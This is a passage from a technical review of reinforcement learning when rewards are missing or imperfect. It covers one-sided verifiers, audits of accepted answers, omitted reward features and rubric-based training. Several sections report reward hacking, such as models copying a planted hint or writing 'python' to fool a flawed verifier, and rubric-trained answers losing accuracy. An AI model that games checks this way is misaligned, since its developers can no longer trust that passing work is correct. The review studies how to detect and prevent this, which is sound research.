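| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.9 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.7 | 32.0 | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
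| Qwen3-8B | 25.4 | 36.5 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |

Obtaining correct answers to randomly chosen questions gave almost no benefit when the model also trained on every unchecked majority vote. Training on these answers alone worked better, which suggests that masking doubtful votes matters at least as much as adding correct answers. CARE came close to full supervision for the smallest and largest models but was four points behind for the middle one. With the smallest model, it needed 40% of the correct answers to match full supervision.

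The random option stands in for semi-supervised methods such as TraPO, but it leaves out TraPO's rule for choosing questions. The experiment therefore shows that a few labels aren't enough by themselves, and it doesn't show whether TraPO's results would hold in other settings.

### Training a judge

Checking an answer may be easier for a model than producing one. In *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*, Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on 200 maths questions with known answers to predict whether a response was correct. They then applied it to responses to 100,000 unlabelled questions and kept the 2,911 that it accepted most confidently. They used these for ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy good responses, rather than for reinforcement learning.

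A half-billion-parameter model scored 30.1% after this training, compared with 26.6% when trained on the 200 labelled questions alone and 30.6% when trained on 3,000 labelled questions. The test had only 500 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 2 points. The researchers also used 500 other questions with known answers to decide when to stop training, so the method needed 700 known answers in total.

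Alternatively, a stronger language model can judge the responses. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, Shen, Tu and Wang (2026) ask such a model whether a response's reasoning is correct and compute the reward from its probabilities of "yes" and "no". If these are 0.8 and 0.2, the reward at the simplest setting is 0.8, and rewards below a chosen threshold become 0. They report gains of 5 to 10 points over training on known answers alone for models with under a billion parameters, and about 1.5 points for one with 6.7 billion. The missing information comes from the stronger model, so the method is less useful to a developer whose own model is already the best available.

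### When only part of the reward needs an answer

Sometimes a missing answer affects only some parts of the reward. Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026), in *DECOMPOSERL*, train a model to check claims against a document. The model splits a claim into smaller questions, answers each one from the document, and then gives a verdict of "supported" or "refuted". Its reward is the sum of seven terms. Four of them, such as correct formatting and asking varied questions, don't depend on the true verdict and stay the same when it is missing. The other three change:

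| Term | With the true verdict | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Is the model's verdict correct? | Dropped |
| Coverage | Can a judge recover the true verdict from the model's answers? | Does the model's verdict match the group's majority? |
| Necessity | Does each answer help the judge reach the true verdict? | Does removing each answer change the verdict? |

Dropping the verification term for unlabelled claims is safe in GRPO because GRPO only compares responses to the same claim, and all of those responses lose the term. If only two of the eight responses in a group lost it, their rewards would not be comparable with those of the other six.

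The new necessity term is riskier. A misleading answer that turns a correct verdict into a wrong one scores −1 when the true verdict is available. Without the true verdict, the same answer scores +1, because removing it changes the verdict. The new coverage term can also reinforce a shared mistake, as any majority vote can.

A similar problem arises when the model replies "I don't know" to one of its own questions. One reward term multiplies three scores for each question: whether the document can answer it, whether it asks about a single point, and whether the model's answer is correct. For "I don't know", the researchers drop the third score, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. If the first two scores are 1 and 0.8, a correct answer and "I don't know" both earn 0.8, while a wrong answer earns 0. This term therefore gives the model no reason to risk an answer, even when the document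 contains the correct one. The coverage term should limit this problem on labelled claims, since a judge can't recover the verdict from "I don't know" replies.

Before training, a 7-billion-parameter model had 83.7% accuracy on nine familiar benchmarks. Training with all the labels raised this to 86.3%, while training with 10% of them raised it to 84.6%, only about a third of the improvement. On two unfamiliar benchmarks, the model reached 69.8% with all the labels and 69.7% with 10%. The researchers had also used the true verdicts to choose the 5,464 training claims, keeping those of medium difficulty and balancing "supported" with "refuted", which a developer with real unlabelled claims couldn't do.

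### When only the easier questions have answers

Questions without known answers are often the hardest, because people solve the easy ones first. The experiments above don't test this situation. Most of them hide known answers within a single collection, so the labelled and unlabelled questions are probably about equally hard on average. The *GeoMin* questions, for example, all come from the harder part of one dataset. Shen and colleagues use different sources, with 919 labelled questions from AIME and 14,110 unlabelled ones from *DAPO*'s collection, but both sets contain competition problems.

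Yang and colleagues come closest, training on 1,000 labelled maths questions and 1,000 unlabelled questions from other subjects. TraPO scored 41.0% on maths and 56.9% on other subjects, compared with 41.9% and 57.8% when all 2,000 questions had labels. Majority voting with the same 1,000 labels scored 35.2% and 45.8%. This is encouraging evidence that TraPO's selection rule can work across subjects, but the questions from other subjects weren't necessarily harder than the maths questions.

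Labels that cover only easy questions could mislead a selection method in two ways. Suppose that when six of eight responses agree, the majority is right on 90% of easy questions but only 50% of hard ones. A classifier trained on easy questions may then accept the majority answer to hard questions far too often. Alternatively, the method may reject most hard questions because the model learns them more slowly, so the model would mainly practise what it can already do. Weighting the labelled questions can't correct either problem if no hard question has a label, just as it couldn't for Open Images categories that nobody checked.

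A model's ability to judge answers may carry over to harder questions better than its ability to produce them. Kato and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which an evaluator trained on easier tasks helped a model improve on harder ones. A developer could estimate how often the trusted majority answers are right on hard questions by paying for answers to a random sample of those questions.

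## What can be learned from a check that catches only some errors?

Even when nobody knows the right answer to a question, a quick check can often show that an answer is wrong. A program that fails a simple test has a bug, but a program that passes may still have one. A check is one-sided if its rejections are reliable but its acceptances are not. The mistake developers usually make with these checks is to count "no fault found" as "correct", which is the reverse of counting unchecked categories as absent.

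Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 30 are right. A test rejects 60 of the 70 wrong answers and accepts the other 40 answers. Every rejection is correct, but 10 of the 40 accepted answers are wrong. If the 100 answers formed a single group in GRPO, each accepted answer would have an advantage of +1.22, so training would make the 10 wrong ones more likely. With correct labels, those 10 would have an advantage of −0.65.

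### How one-sided real checks are

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) measured the errors of three kinds of check on answers from the language models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. For programming problems, the check was a few public tests (about two per problem in the CodeContests set), and a larger set of tests determined whether the program was correct. For ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles about who lives in which house, the check covered the format and the permitted values but not the clues. For OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the model searched its own answers for mistakes. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B.

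| Problems | Check | Rejected answers that were wrong | Accepted answers that were wrong | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO (programming) | Public tests | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Public tests | 100% | 24.0% | 89.2% |
| CodeContests (programming) | Public tests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| ZebraLogic (puzzles) | Format and permitted values | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
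| OlympiadBench (maths) | The model itself | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

The first four checks never reject a correct answer, as long as the tests are right. The maths check rarely does, because its instructions tell the model to reject an answer only for a specific error that changes the result. But it misses seven in eight wrong answers.

Even if a check catches most errors, most of the answers it accepts can still be wrong. The TACO tests catch almost as many errors as the CodeContests tests, yet about two thirds of the accepted TACO programs are wrong, compared with a fifth for CodeContests. This is because the model writes fewer correct programs on TACO. The figures imply that about 6% of its TACO attempts are correct, compared with 25% of its CodeContests attempts.

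### Training on rejections alone

Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO), from Xu and colleagues, trains on rejected answers and treats accepted ones as unlabelled. This reverses the setup of positive-unlabelled learning, where the known labels are positive. A developer who knew what share of accepted answers were wrong could try to correct for those errors, but measuring that share requires the missing labels, and the share can rise as the model learns to pass the check.

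The loss for a rejected response is

(2/β) × log(1 + e^(βΔ))

where Δ is the response's log-probability under the current policy minus its log-probability under the original model, and β is a constant, set to 0.1 in the experiments. The gradient with respect to the log-probability is 2σ(βΔ). It is 1 at the start, when Δ is 0, but falls to 0.24 when Δ is −20 and to 0.01 when Δ is −50. For a response of 1,000 tokens, a Δ of −20 means that each token has become about 2% less likely on average. Training therefore mostly leaves a response alone once it is clearly less likely than it was. The loss comes from research on unlearning, which tries to remove unwanted behaviour from a model without damaging its other abilities.

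A rejection shows the model what to avoid, but the probability taken from a rejected response has to go somewhere. If every response in the group failed, it may well go to new failures. NOPO therefore multiplies the loss by the share of the group that the check accepted. For a group of 16 responses at the start of training, this gives:

| Accepted | Rejected | Group weight | Total push without the weight | Total push with the weight |
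|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.25 | 12 | 3 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.5 | 8 | 4 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.75 | 4 | 3 |

The weight makes training skip questions where every attempt failed and concentrate on those with mixed results. Without it, the questions where every attempt failed would have the most influence on training. Accepted responses affect only the weight and get no individual reward.

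### Better with many attempts, worse with one

Xu and colleagues compared NOPO with GRPO, using the same checks for both. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved at least once in 16 attempts, according to the full tests or the answer key.

| Problems | 4B, before training | 4B, GRPO | 4B, NOPO | 8B, before training | 8B, GRPO | 8B, NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 13.6 | 15.9 | 19.5 | 16.1 | 17.0 | 20.0 |
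| CodeContests | 41.2 | 43.8 | 50.5 | 43.1 | 49.6 | 55.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 34.4 | 36.2 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 37.1 | 42.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 71.3 | 74.4 | 79.4 | 56.3 | 60.6 | 66.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 73.8 | 74.4 | 75.3 | 74.4 | 77.0 | 76.5 |
| Average | 46.9 | 48.9 | 52.9 | 44.9 | 48.3 | 52.1 |

NOPO did better in nine of the ten comparisons. It lost on OlympiadBench with the 8B model, where the check caught only 9% of wrong answers and so gave NOPO little to learn from. Most of the average gain came from the group weight. Without it, the 8B model averaged 49.4, only about one point above GRPO.

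With a single attempt, the ranking reverses. On CodeContests, the 4B model solved 26.9% of problems after NOPO and 37.2% after GRPO. On LiveCodeBench, it solved 25.3% after NOPO and 29.4% after GRPO, compared with 26.0% before training. NOPO was ahead on both sets by the eighth attempt. With 512 attempts on CodeContests, the model solved 67.0% of problems after NOPO, 48.5% after GRPO and 51.1% before training.

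GRPO is therefore the better choice for someone who wants one answer. Generating many attempts is useful only to someone who can pick out a correct one, and a one-sided check can't always do that. After NOPO training, 17% of the CodeContests programs that passed the public tests were still wrong.

The main experiments tested each model on the same problems it was trained on, although training never used the true verdicts. A test on new problems is more convincing. After training on CodeContests, the 4B model averaged 29.5% on three other programming sets with NOPO and 23.3% with GRPO, compared with 23.7% before training. Training mostly on rejections for too long can make a model's output increasingly random, so the researchers kept the last version saved before they saw this happen.

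### What the training record cannot reveal

A model trained only on rejections can still learn to pass the check, because the probabilities of acceptance and rejection add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other. On average, and without NOPO's extra weights, suppressing rejected answers pushes the model in the same direction as rewarding accepted ones. The two methods probably differ in practice because training uses only a few sampled responses. Rewarding a sampled response makes that response more likely, while suppressing one spreads its probability over all the alternatives. This would help explain NOPO's advantage with many attempts.

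In the opening example, if training removed the 60 rejected answers and scaled up the other 40 equally, accuracy would rise from 30% to 75%. To improve further, the model would have to favour the 30 right answers over the 10 wrong ones, but the check does not distinguish between them.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that no analysis of the training record can reveal whether the check has accepted wrong answers. For example, two worlds could differ only in which answers are correct, so that all 40 accepted answers are right in one and 10 of them are wrong in the other. The check gives the same verdicts in both worlds, so with the same random choices, the model writes the same responses and goes through the same updates, and every log and gradient is identical. An alarm based on this record must therefore go off equally often in both worlds, which means its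 detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't reveal which ones. Suppose the accepted programs are of two kinds, A and B, and that only A is correct in one case and only B in another. A correction that makes B rarer without making A rarer removes errors in the first case and correct answers in the second. The record of accepted programs is the same in both cases, so no correction based on it can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. This applies to NOPO and to the common practice of penalising a model for moving far from its starting point.

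The same obstacle made it impossible to identify the harm rate among unrated responses. But the proof rules out only a guarantee that holds in every possible world, so a method may still work well on a particular task. The proof also assumes that the developer knows nothing about correctness beyond the verdicts, whereas someone who reads the programs and understands the task can rule out many of the possible worlds.

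### When accepted errors take over

Here p is the share of answers the check accepts, and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the check never rejects a correct answer, accuracy is p × (1 − q). In the opening example, this is 0.4 × 0.75 = 30%. If training raised p to 0.6 and q to 0.6, the reward would rise by half while accuracy fell to 24%. This is reward hacking, in which the reward goes up while performance on the intended task goes down.

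Whether it happens depends partly on where the model starts. In the simplest case, a question has three possible answers: a right one, a wrong one that the check accepts, and one that it rejects. Each answer has its own adjustable score. Moya and colleagues show that the log-odds of the accepted error against the right answer then change at the rate

(1 − p) × (probability of the accepted error − probability of the right answer)

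so whichever of the two is more common at the start pulls further ahead. In larger simulations, acceptance always rose, but accuracy rose throughout only when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start. At 30%, accuracy rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

Real networks share parameters between answers, which complicates this. A change that makes right answers more likely than rejected ones may raise the probability of accepted errors even more, or it may keep that probability down. A low starting error rate is therefore reassuring, but it doesn't guarantee a low error rate after training.

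### Auditing some of the accepted answers

New information about correctness has to come from outside the check. Moya and colleagues use audits, in which a trusted judge labels some of the accepted answers. The developer uses the audited errors to estimate h, the direction in parameter space that makes accepted errors more likely, and moves the model's parameters in the opposite direction. This plain correction can also make correct answers less likely, because the same parameters produce both correct answers and errors.

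The projected version removes the part of h that would change the acceptance rate. With g for the gradient of the acceptance rate, the model moves against

h − (g·h / g·g) × g

For example, if g is (1, 0) and h is (0.6, 0.8), the model moves against (0, 0.8). Accepted answers are either right or wrong, so if the correction doesn't change the acceptance rate, correct answers rise by as much as accepted errors fall. By the theorem, accepted errors fall and correct answers rise as long as the audits cover every accepted error and the correction is strong enough to outweigh the effect of the reward.

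The researchers tried this on Qwen2-0.5B. The model has to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table of rules, which gives a 12-digit answer. The verifier checks only the last two digits. Each prompt also contains a hint with the correct last two digits and at least one mistake before them, so copying it earns the full reward for a wrong answer. The next table shows average results on test prompts after 20 rounds of training.

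| Training | Accepted answers audited | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO | None | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Projected correction | All | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction | Half | 99.1% | 93.9% |
| Projected correction | A quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| Plain correction | All | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Plain correction | A quarter | 99.5% | 96.1% |

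With GRPO, the model learned to pass the check nearly every time but almost stopped solving the task. Auditing a quarter of accepted answers, about 72 per run, reversed this. The model ended slightly more accurate with the plain correction than with the projected one, so the projection isn't essential here. It did help early on, and after five rounds with full auditing the model was correct 85.0% of the time with the projection and 65.6% without it.

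The theorem doesn't cover the runs with partial audits, because it assumes that audits reach every accepted error. But in those runs each accepted answer had the same chance of an audit, so propensity weighting made the estimate of h right on average. Weighting can't make up for a kind of error that nobody ever audits. In a simulation where audits always covered the same answers, errors remained common when that set was small.

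The task also made auditing easy. The researchers had first trained the model on examples of copying the hint, so this shortcut was common from the start and probably accounted for most accepted errors. The audits were always correct. A model that uses dozens of different shortcuts to pass its tests would probably need many more audits.

### When the check rejects correct answers

Some checks make the opposite error and reject correct answers. A rule-based maths checker, for example, may reject 12/36 when the answer key has 1/3. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, cite an analysis in which over 38% of the responses that such a checker rejected were correct. Training only on rejections from this checker would suppress many correct answers.

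An imperfect verifier can be described by two error rates. It accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a right one with probability r. If a is 0.1 and r is 0.2, a right answer receives an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.1. The gap is 1 − a − r = 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier.

One way to correct for this is to rescale the rewards so that right answers again average 1 and wrong ones 0. That requires both rates, and it magnifies noise when the gap is small. The forward correction needs only r. It multiplies the gradient that would make a response more likely by r if the check accepted the response and by −(1 − r) if it rejected it. Here those weights are +0.2 and −0.8:

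- A right answer gets 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 on average.
- A wrong answer gets 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 on average.

If r is zero, the weights are 0 and −1, so the method trains only on rejections. NOPO starts from the same rule, then adds a group weight and a loss that fades.

Cai and colleagues estimate r through appeals, in which a small language model rechecks a random sample of the rejected answers. Suppose the checker accepts 400 of 1,000 answers and rejects 600. If the small model rechecks 60 of the rejected answers and reverses 10, about 100 of the 600 were probably correct. If the 400 accepted answers are all correct, the estimate of r is 100/500 = 0.2.

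The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks with one attempt per question. "Appeals" means that successful appeals changed the reward but the forward correction was not used.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Appeals | Appeals with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
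| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The correction added 1.4 to 2.4 points to the rule-based checker's results. Appeals alone did worse than the plain checker on three of the four models, perhaps because the small model sometimes accepts wrong answers. Such mistakes would do less harm when the small model's verdicts are used only to estimate r. The estimate may not need to be precise, since in a test with simulated errors and a true r of 0.2, results barely changed when the researchers set r anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3.

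### Random and persistent errors

The forward correction assumes that the check errs at random among right answers and among wrong ones. Suppose a check never rejects a right answer and accepts 10% of wrong ones. If each wrong answer has a 10% chance of being accepted each time it is checked, it earns 0.1 on average, while a right answer earns 1. The signal is weaker than with a perfect check, but it still favours right answers. If the check always accepts the same 10% of wrong answers, each of those earns 1 every time. More training doesn't average this error away, and a model can earn the full reward by learning to produce those answers.

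In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the kind of error matters more than its rate. In one study, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for a random 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark, compared with 75.9% without errors. This tolerance depends on the model, as Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. In another study, Egashira and colleagues added a flaw to a verifier for arithmetic tasks so that it accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". Training with this verifier led to 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a correct one. Preventing the collapse required a trusted verifier at every second step, and even then the model kept writing "python".

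A flaw in the check does most harm when the model already produces the trigger occasionally and the trigger is reliably rewarded. When the researchers made a trigger work only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi also point out that neither of Cai and colleagues' corrections has been tested on exploitable errors like these.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found in a preregistered experiment that persistent errors don't always take over. The experiment used MBPP, a collection of short programming tasks with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which has about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps, rewarding one with the MBPP tests and the other with the MBPP+ tests, and repeated this with five random seeds.

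The original tests gave 8.4 points more reward during training, but on new tasks the two versions differed by only 0.2 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.4 to 0.7. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests didn't grow during training, in this model or in two other small ones.

This could be because the original tests had no single weakness to exploit. The models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program before training, and on the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. When a right and a wrong program both passed, they received the same reward, so training did not favor the wrong one. The digit task was different because copying the hint worked on every prompt. Zhang limits the result to small models and short training, and a more capable model might find a shortcut that these models missed.

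The study also suggests that not every rejection is sound. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones, and confirmed only 48% as wrong. Many of the others failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs, different conventions or time limits. A developer who adds tests to catch wrongly accepted programs can therefore cause correct ones to be rejected.

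Sampling a few programs before training showed on which tasks the original tests were likely to reward incorrect programs. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests during training. On tasks with at least one such failure in the initial sample, 46% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the other tasks. A developer with a small budget for audits or better tests could start with the tasks that this method flags, while still auditing a few of the others at random.

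## What happens to features that the reward leaves out?

A programmer who rewards a robot for crossing a room quickly may never think about the vase in its path. The robot can see every reward she defined, so this is a different problem from hidden rewards. Her reward simply has no term for something she cares about. Researchers often model a reward as a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

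Leaving a feature out of the reward has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. A robot whose reward omits vases will break one to save a single step, even though the programmer made no judgement about what vases are worth.

### When features compete for resources

Suppose a household robot divides ten hours a week between cleaning (a hours) and gardening (b hours). The owner's utility, a measure of how well the result suits her, is ln a + ln b, so each extra hour on a task is worth less than the one before. The robot's reward depends only on the cleaning.

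| Cleaning | Gardening | Reward | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 9.999 | −4.61 |

The reward cannot exceed 10, but the utility can fall without limit. Between the last two rows, the robot's reward rises by less than 0.1 while the owner's utility falls by 4.6.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse the general case, in which people care about L attributes of the world but the stated reward, or proxy, includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point increasing one attribute reduces another. The robot increases the proxy as far as it can.

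Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the robot could lower it further and spend the freed resources on something the proxy rewards. This need not be disastrous if the lowest possible value is high enough. For example, if a fixed timer guaranteed the garden one hour a week, the owner's utility would stop falling at 2.20.

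The second theorem gives conditions under which utility falls below any level, however low:

- For every utility level, the possible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable.
- Some omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The result then holds for every incomplete proxy that rises with the attributes it includes. The robot example fits the model if we measure the attributes as ln a and ln b, which have no lower bound. Diminishing returns make the first condition more likely to hold, because the rewarded attributes add less and less utility as they grow.

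### What the result depends on

The theorem assumes that the robot never stops optimising. Suppose it starts with two hours of cleaning and eight of gardening, which gives the owner a utility of 2.77. If only cleaning is rewarded, the robot moves hours from gardening to cleaning. Utility rises to 3.22 at five hours each, then falls back to 2.77 at eight hours of cleaning. If the robot stops anywhere between these two splits, the owner is better off than at the start, even though the reward omits gardening.

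The theorem also assumes that the robot can trade one attribute for another. If picking toys up off the floor makes a room both tidier and safer, a robot rewarded only for tidiness will also make the room safer, at least until the floor is clear.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a related argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Under their conditions, almost any fixed reward that depends only on outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, meaning a result worse than a safety threshold. They set that threshold no higher than what an agent could achieve with no knowledge of its surroundings or its designer's wishes. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

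Marklund and colleagues argue that a designer would have to communicate an impractically large amount of information to specify a safe reward. If people choose the better answer in 10,000 given pairs, their choices carry at most 10,000 bits of information about what they want. The researchers apply the same argument to rewards based on a written constitution, a list of principles for a model's behaviour. A longer document can cover more, but its length still limits how much it can convey. These results concern very strong optimisation, and they don't show how close any present system is to that level of optimisation.

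Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. The first requires the robot to leave every omitted attribute as it was. If the robot starts with two hours of cleaning, five of gardening and three idle, it can use only the idle hours, and utility rises from 2.30 to 3.22. Under this requirement, and with a suitable proxy, every gain in reward is also a gain in utility. This is difficult because the robot has to protect attributes that nobody has listed for it.

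The other remedy is to keep updating the proxy. This guarantees nothing if the robot may ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a rewarded one. In that worst case, the best policy is to switch the robot off at once. Updating does provide a guarantee if the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough, and always has a proxy that includes the attributes where extra resources would currently help most. In the example, the owner would reward cleaning at first, then stop or change the reward near five hours. She can do this only if she notices the garden, which is hard to expect if she left it out of the reward because she forgot about it.

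### Treating the reward as evidence

A robot could instead remain uncertain about anything the reward leaves out. In inverse reward design, from Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, the robot treats the stated reward as evidence about the true one. It assumes that the designer chose a reward that works well in the settings she had in mind:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the resulting behaviour in training)

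Here β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Suppose she tested the robot on a map with grass and dirt but no lava. The robot can learn from her penalty for grass, because a different penalty would have changed its route. Any weight on lava would have led to the same route, so the robot learns nothing from her leaving lava out and keeps whatever range of lava weights it considered possible beforehand.

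A robot that maximises expected reward acts on the average of the weights it considers possible, so uncertainty alone doesn't make it cautious. Suppose each step scores −1, a shortcut takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, and a detour takes eight. If the robot believes the weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10, the average is zero and it takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case among rewards sampled from its beliefs. The shortcut's worst score is −14 and the detour's is −8, so the robot takes the detour.

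"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on small grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, while 5% of the test map was lava. Robots that used inverse reward design entered the lava less often than robots that followed the stated reward literally, even when the robots had no lava detector and saw only 50 numbers describing each square. The task became much harder when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because it could mistake lava for the target and the robot then had no way to tell them apart.

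Like the minimax rule for rewards that an agent can never see, this method makes the robot avoid unfamiliar good things, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

### Inferring preferences from the state of a room

The state of a room may be evidence of what people want. If someone has lived there for a year and the vase is still intact, she has probably been avoiding it. Suppose she has a 40% chance of breaking the vase each time she crosses the room if she doesn't care about it, and a 1% chance if she does. After one crossing, the vase is 1.65 times as likely to be intact if she cares about it than if she doesn't. After ten crossings, it is about 150 times as likely.

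Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turn this idea into an algorithm. It searches for the reward that makes the present state most likely, taking into account all the ways a person could have acted before the robot arrived, and adds this inferred reward to the stated one. They compared the algorithm with following the stated reward alone, with penalising any change to the room's features, and with penalising actions that put some states out of reach. The table shows whether the robot did what the person wanted in six small simulated tests.

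| Test | Stated reward | Penalise change | Penalise lost states | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the way to a door | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid a moving toy train | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pick apples, with no stated reward | No | No | No | Yes |
| Keep a train in batteries, stated in the reward | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Keep a train in batteries, not stated | No | No | No | Yes |
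| Avoid a vase that the person never went near | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Penalising change fails badly with the toy train because the robot immediately breaks the train to stop it moving. Both penalties also discourage side effects that people want, such as using up a battery to keep the train running. A result of "partly" means that the robot succeeded only when the penalty was small.

The last row shows the main weakness of inferring preferences. The vase was nowhere near the person's route, so she would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it. The robot therefore had no evidence that she cared, and it broke the vase. The robot did avoid the vase when it didn't know where the person had started, because it then considered routes on which she could have broken it.

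The inferred preferences can also be wrong in ways that the tests don't penalize. When the person had used one of her two batteries to run the train, the algorithm inferred both that she wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries, because either preference could explain the state of the room almost equally well. The algorithm also has to assume how long she had been acting. If the assumed period is far too long, two apples in the basket suggest that she hardly wanted apples.

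The algorithm needs a full model of how the world changes and a hand-written list of features, both of which are realistic only for tiny environments. Shah and colleagues also point out that people value some things they didn't produce. The air contains oxygen regardless of what people do, so a robot that looks only for the results of human choices would not learn that people need it.

### Asking about what the teaching missed

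A robot that can detect where its instructions are weak can ask about those points. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a robot arm that learns from demonstrations, such as a person showing it how to carry a mug of coffee. The person may keep the mug well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to people. An earlier method by the same researchers uses variation in the demonstrations to detect which features the person neglected, and a language model picks out features that are irrelevant to the task.

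The new method gives each group of features a different starting belief:

| Feature | Example | Starting belief about its weight |
|---|---|---|
| Taught well | Distance to the laptop | Keep what the demonstrations showed |
| Neglected | Distance to a person | Any value is equally plausible |
| Irrelevant | Distance to an apple | Close to zero |

The robot then shows the person pairs of movements and asks which she prefers, choosing the pairs whose answers should reduce its uncertainty most. Most of that uncertainty is about the neglected features, so most of the questions are about them. The standard method instead starts with misleading evidence about these features from the demonstrations, and uses its first questions to correct that evidence.

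In simulations with two tasks and one or two neglected features, the new method did 13.0% better than the standard one after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions, when the person had neglected both the robot's distance to a human and whether it pointed a utensil at them.

The robot can also name the neglected feature and ask the person to focus on it. In a study with 12 people, the new starting beliefs and these explanations each improved what the robot learned, and they worked better together. But the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study doesn't test what happens when the robot identifies the wrong ones. In simulation, wrongly treating a well-taught feature as neglected discarded useful information and gave the robot a worse start.

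Focusing on one feature leaves out how people trade it off against others. Answers about distance to a person alone don't show how much extra distance from the person is worth if it brings the mug closer to the laptop. In simulations with one neglected feature, the benefit of the explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. One participant wasn't sure how to weigh the named feature against the others.

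The method also depends on a list of candidate features. If nobody lists "spilling coffee on the carpet", the robot can't ask about it. If the language model wrongly labels a feature irrelevant, the robot starts with a weight near zero for that feature, which is the mistake the method is meant to prevent.

### What rubrics leave out

Developers of language models now face the same problem with rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria for answers to one prompt, such as "mentions that the drug can cause drowsiness". A second model, the judge, marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Developers can therefore train on open-ended questions with no answer key, but any quality without a criterion has a weight of zero.

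Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions in this way, with a strong judge that agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 92% of criteria. The panel then compared answers from before and after training. With the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, its ratings changed as follows:

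| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

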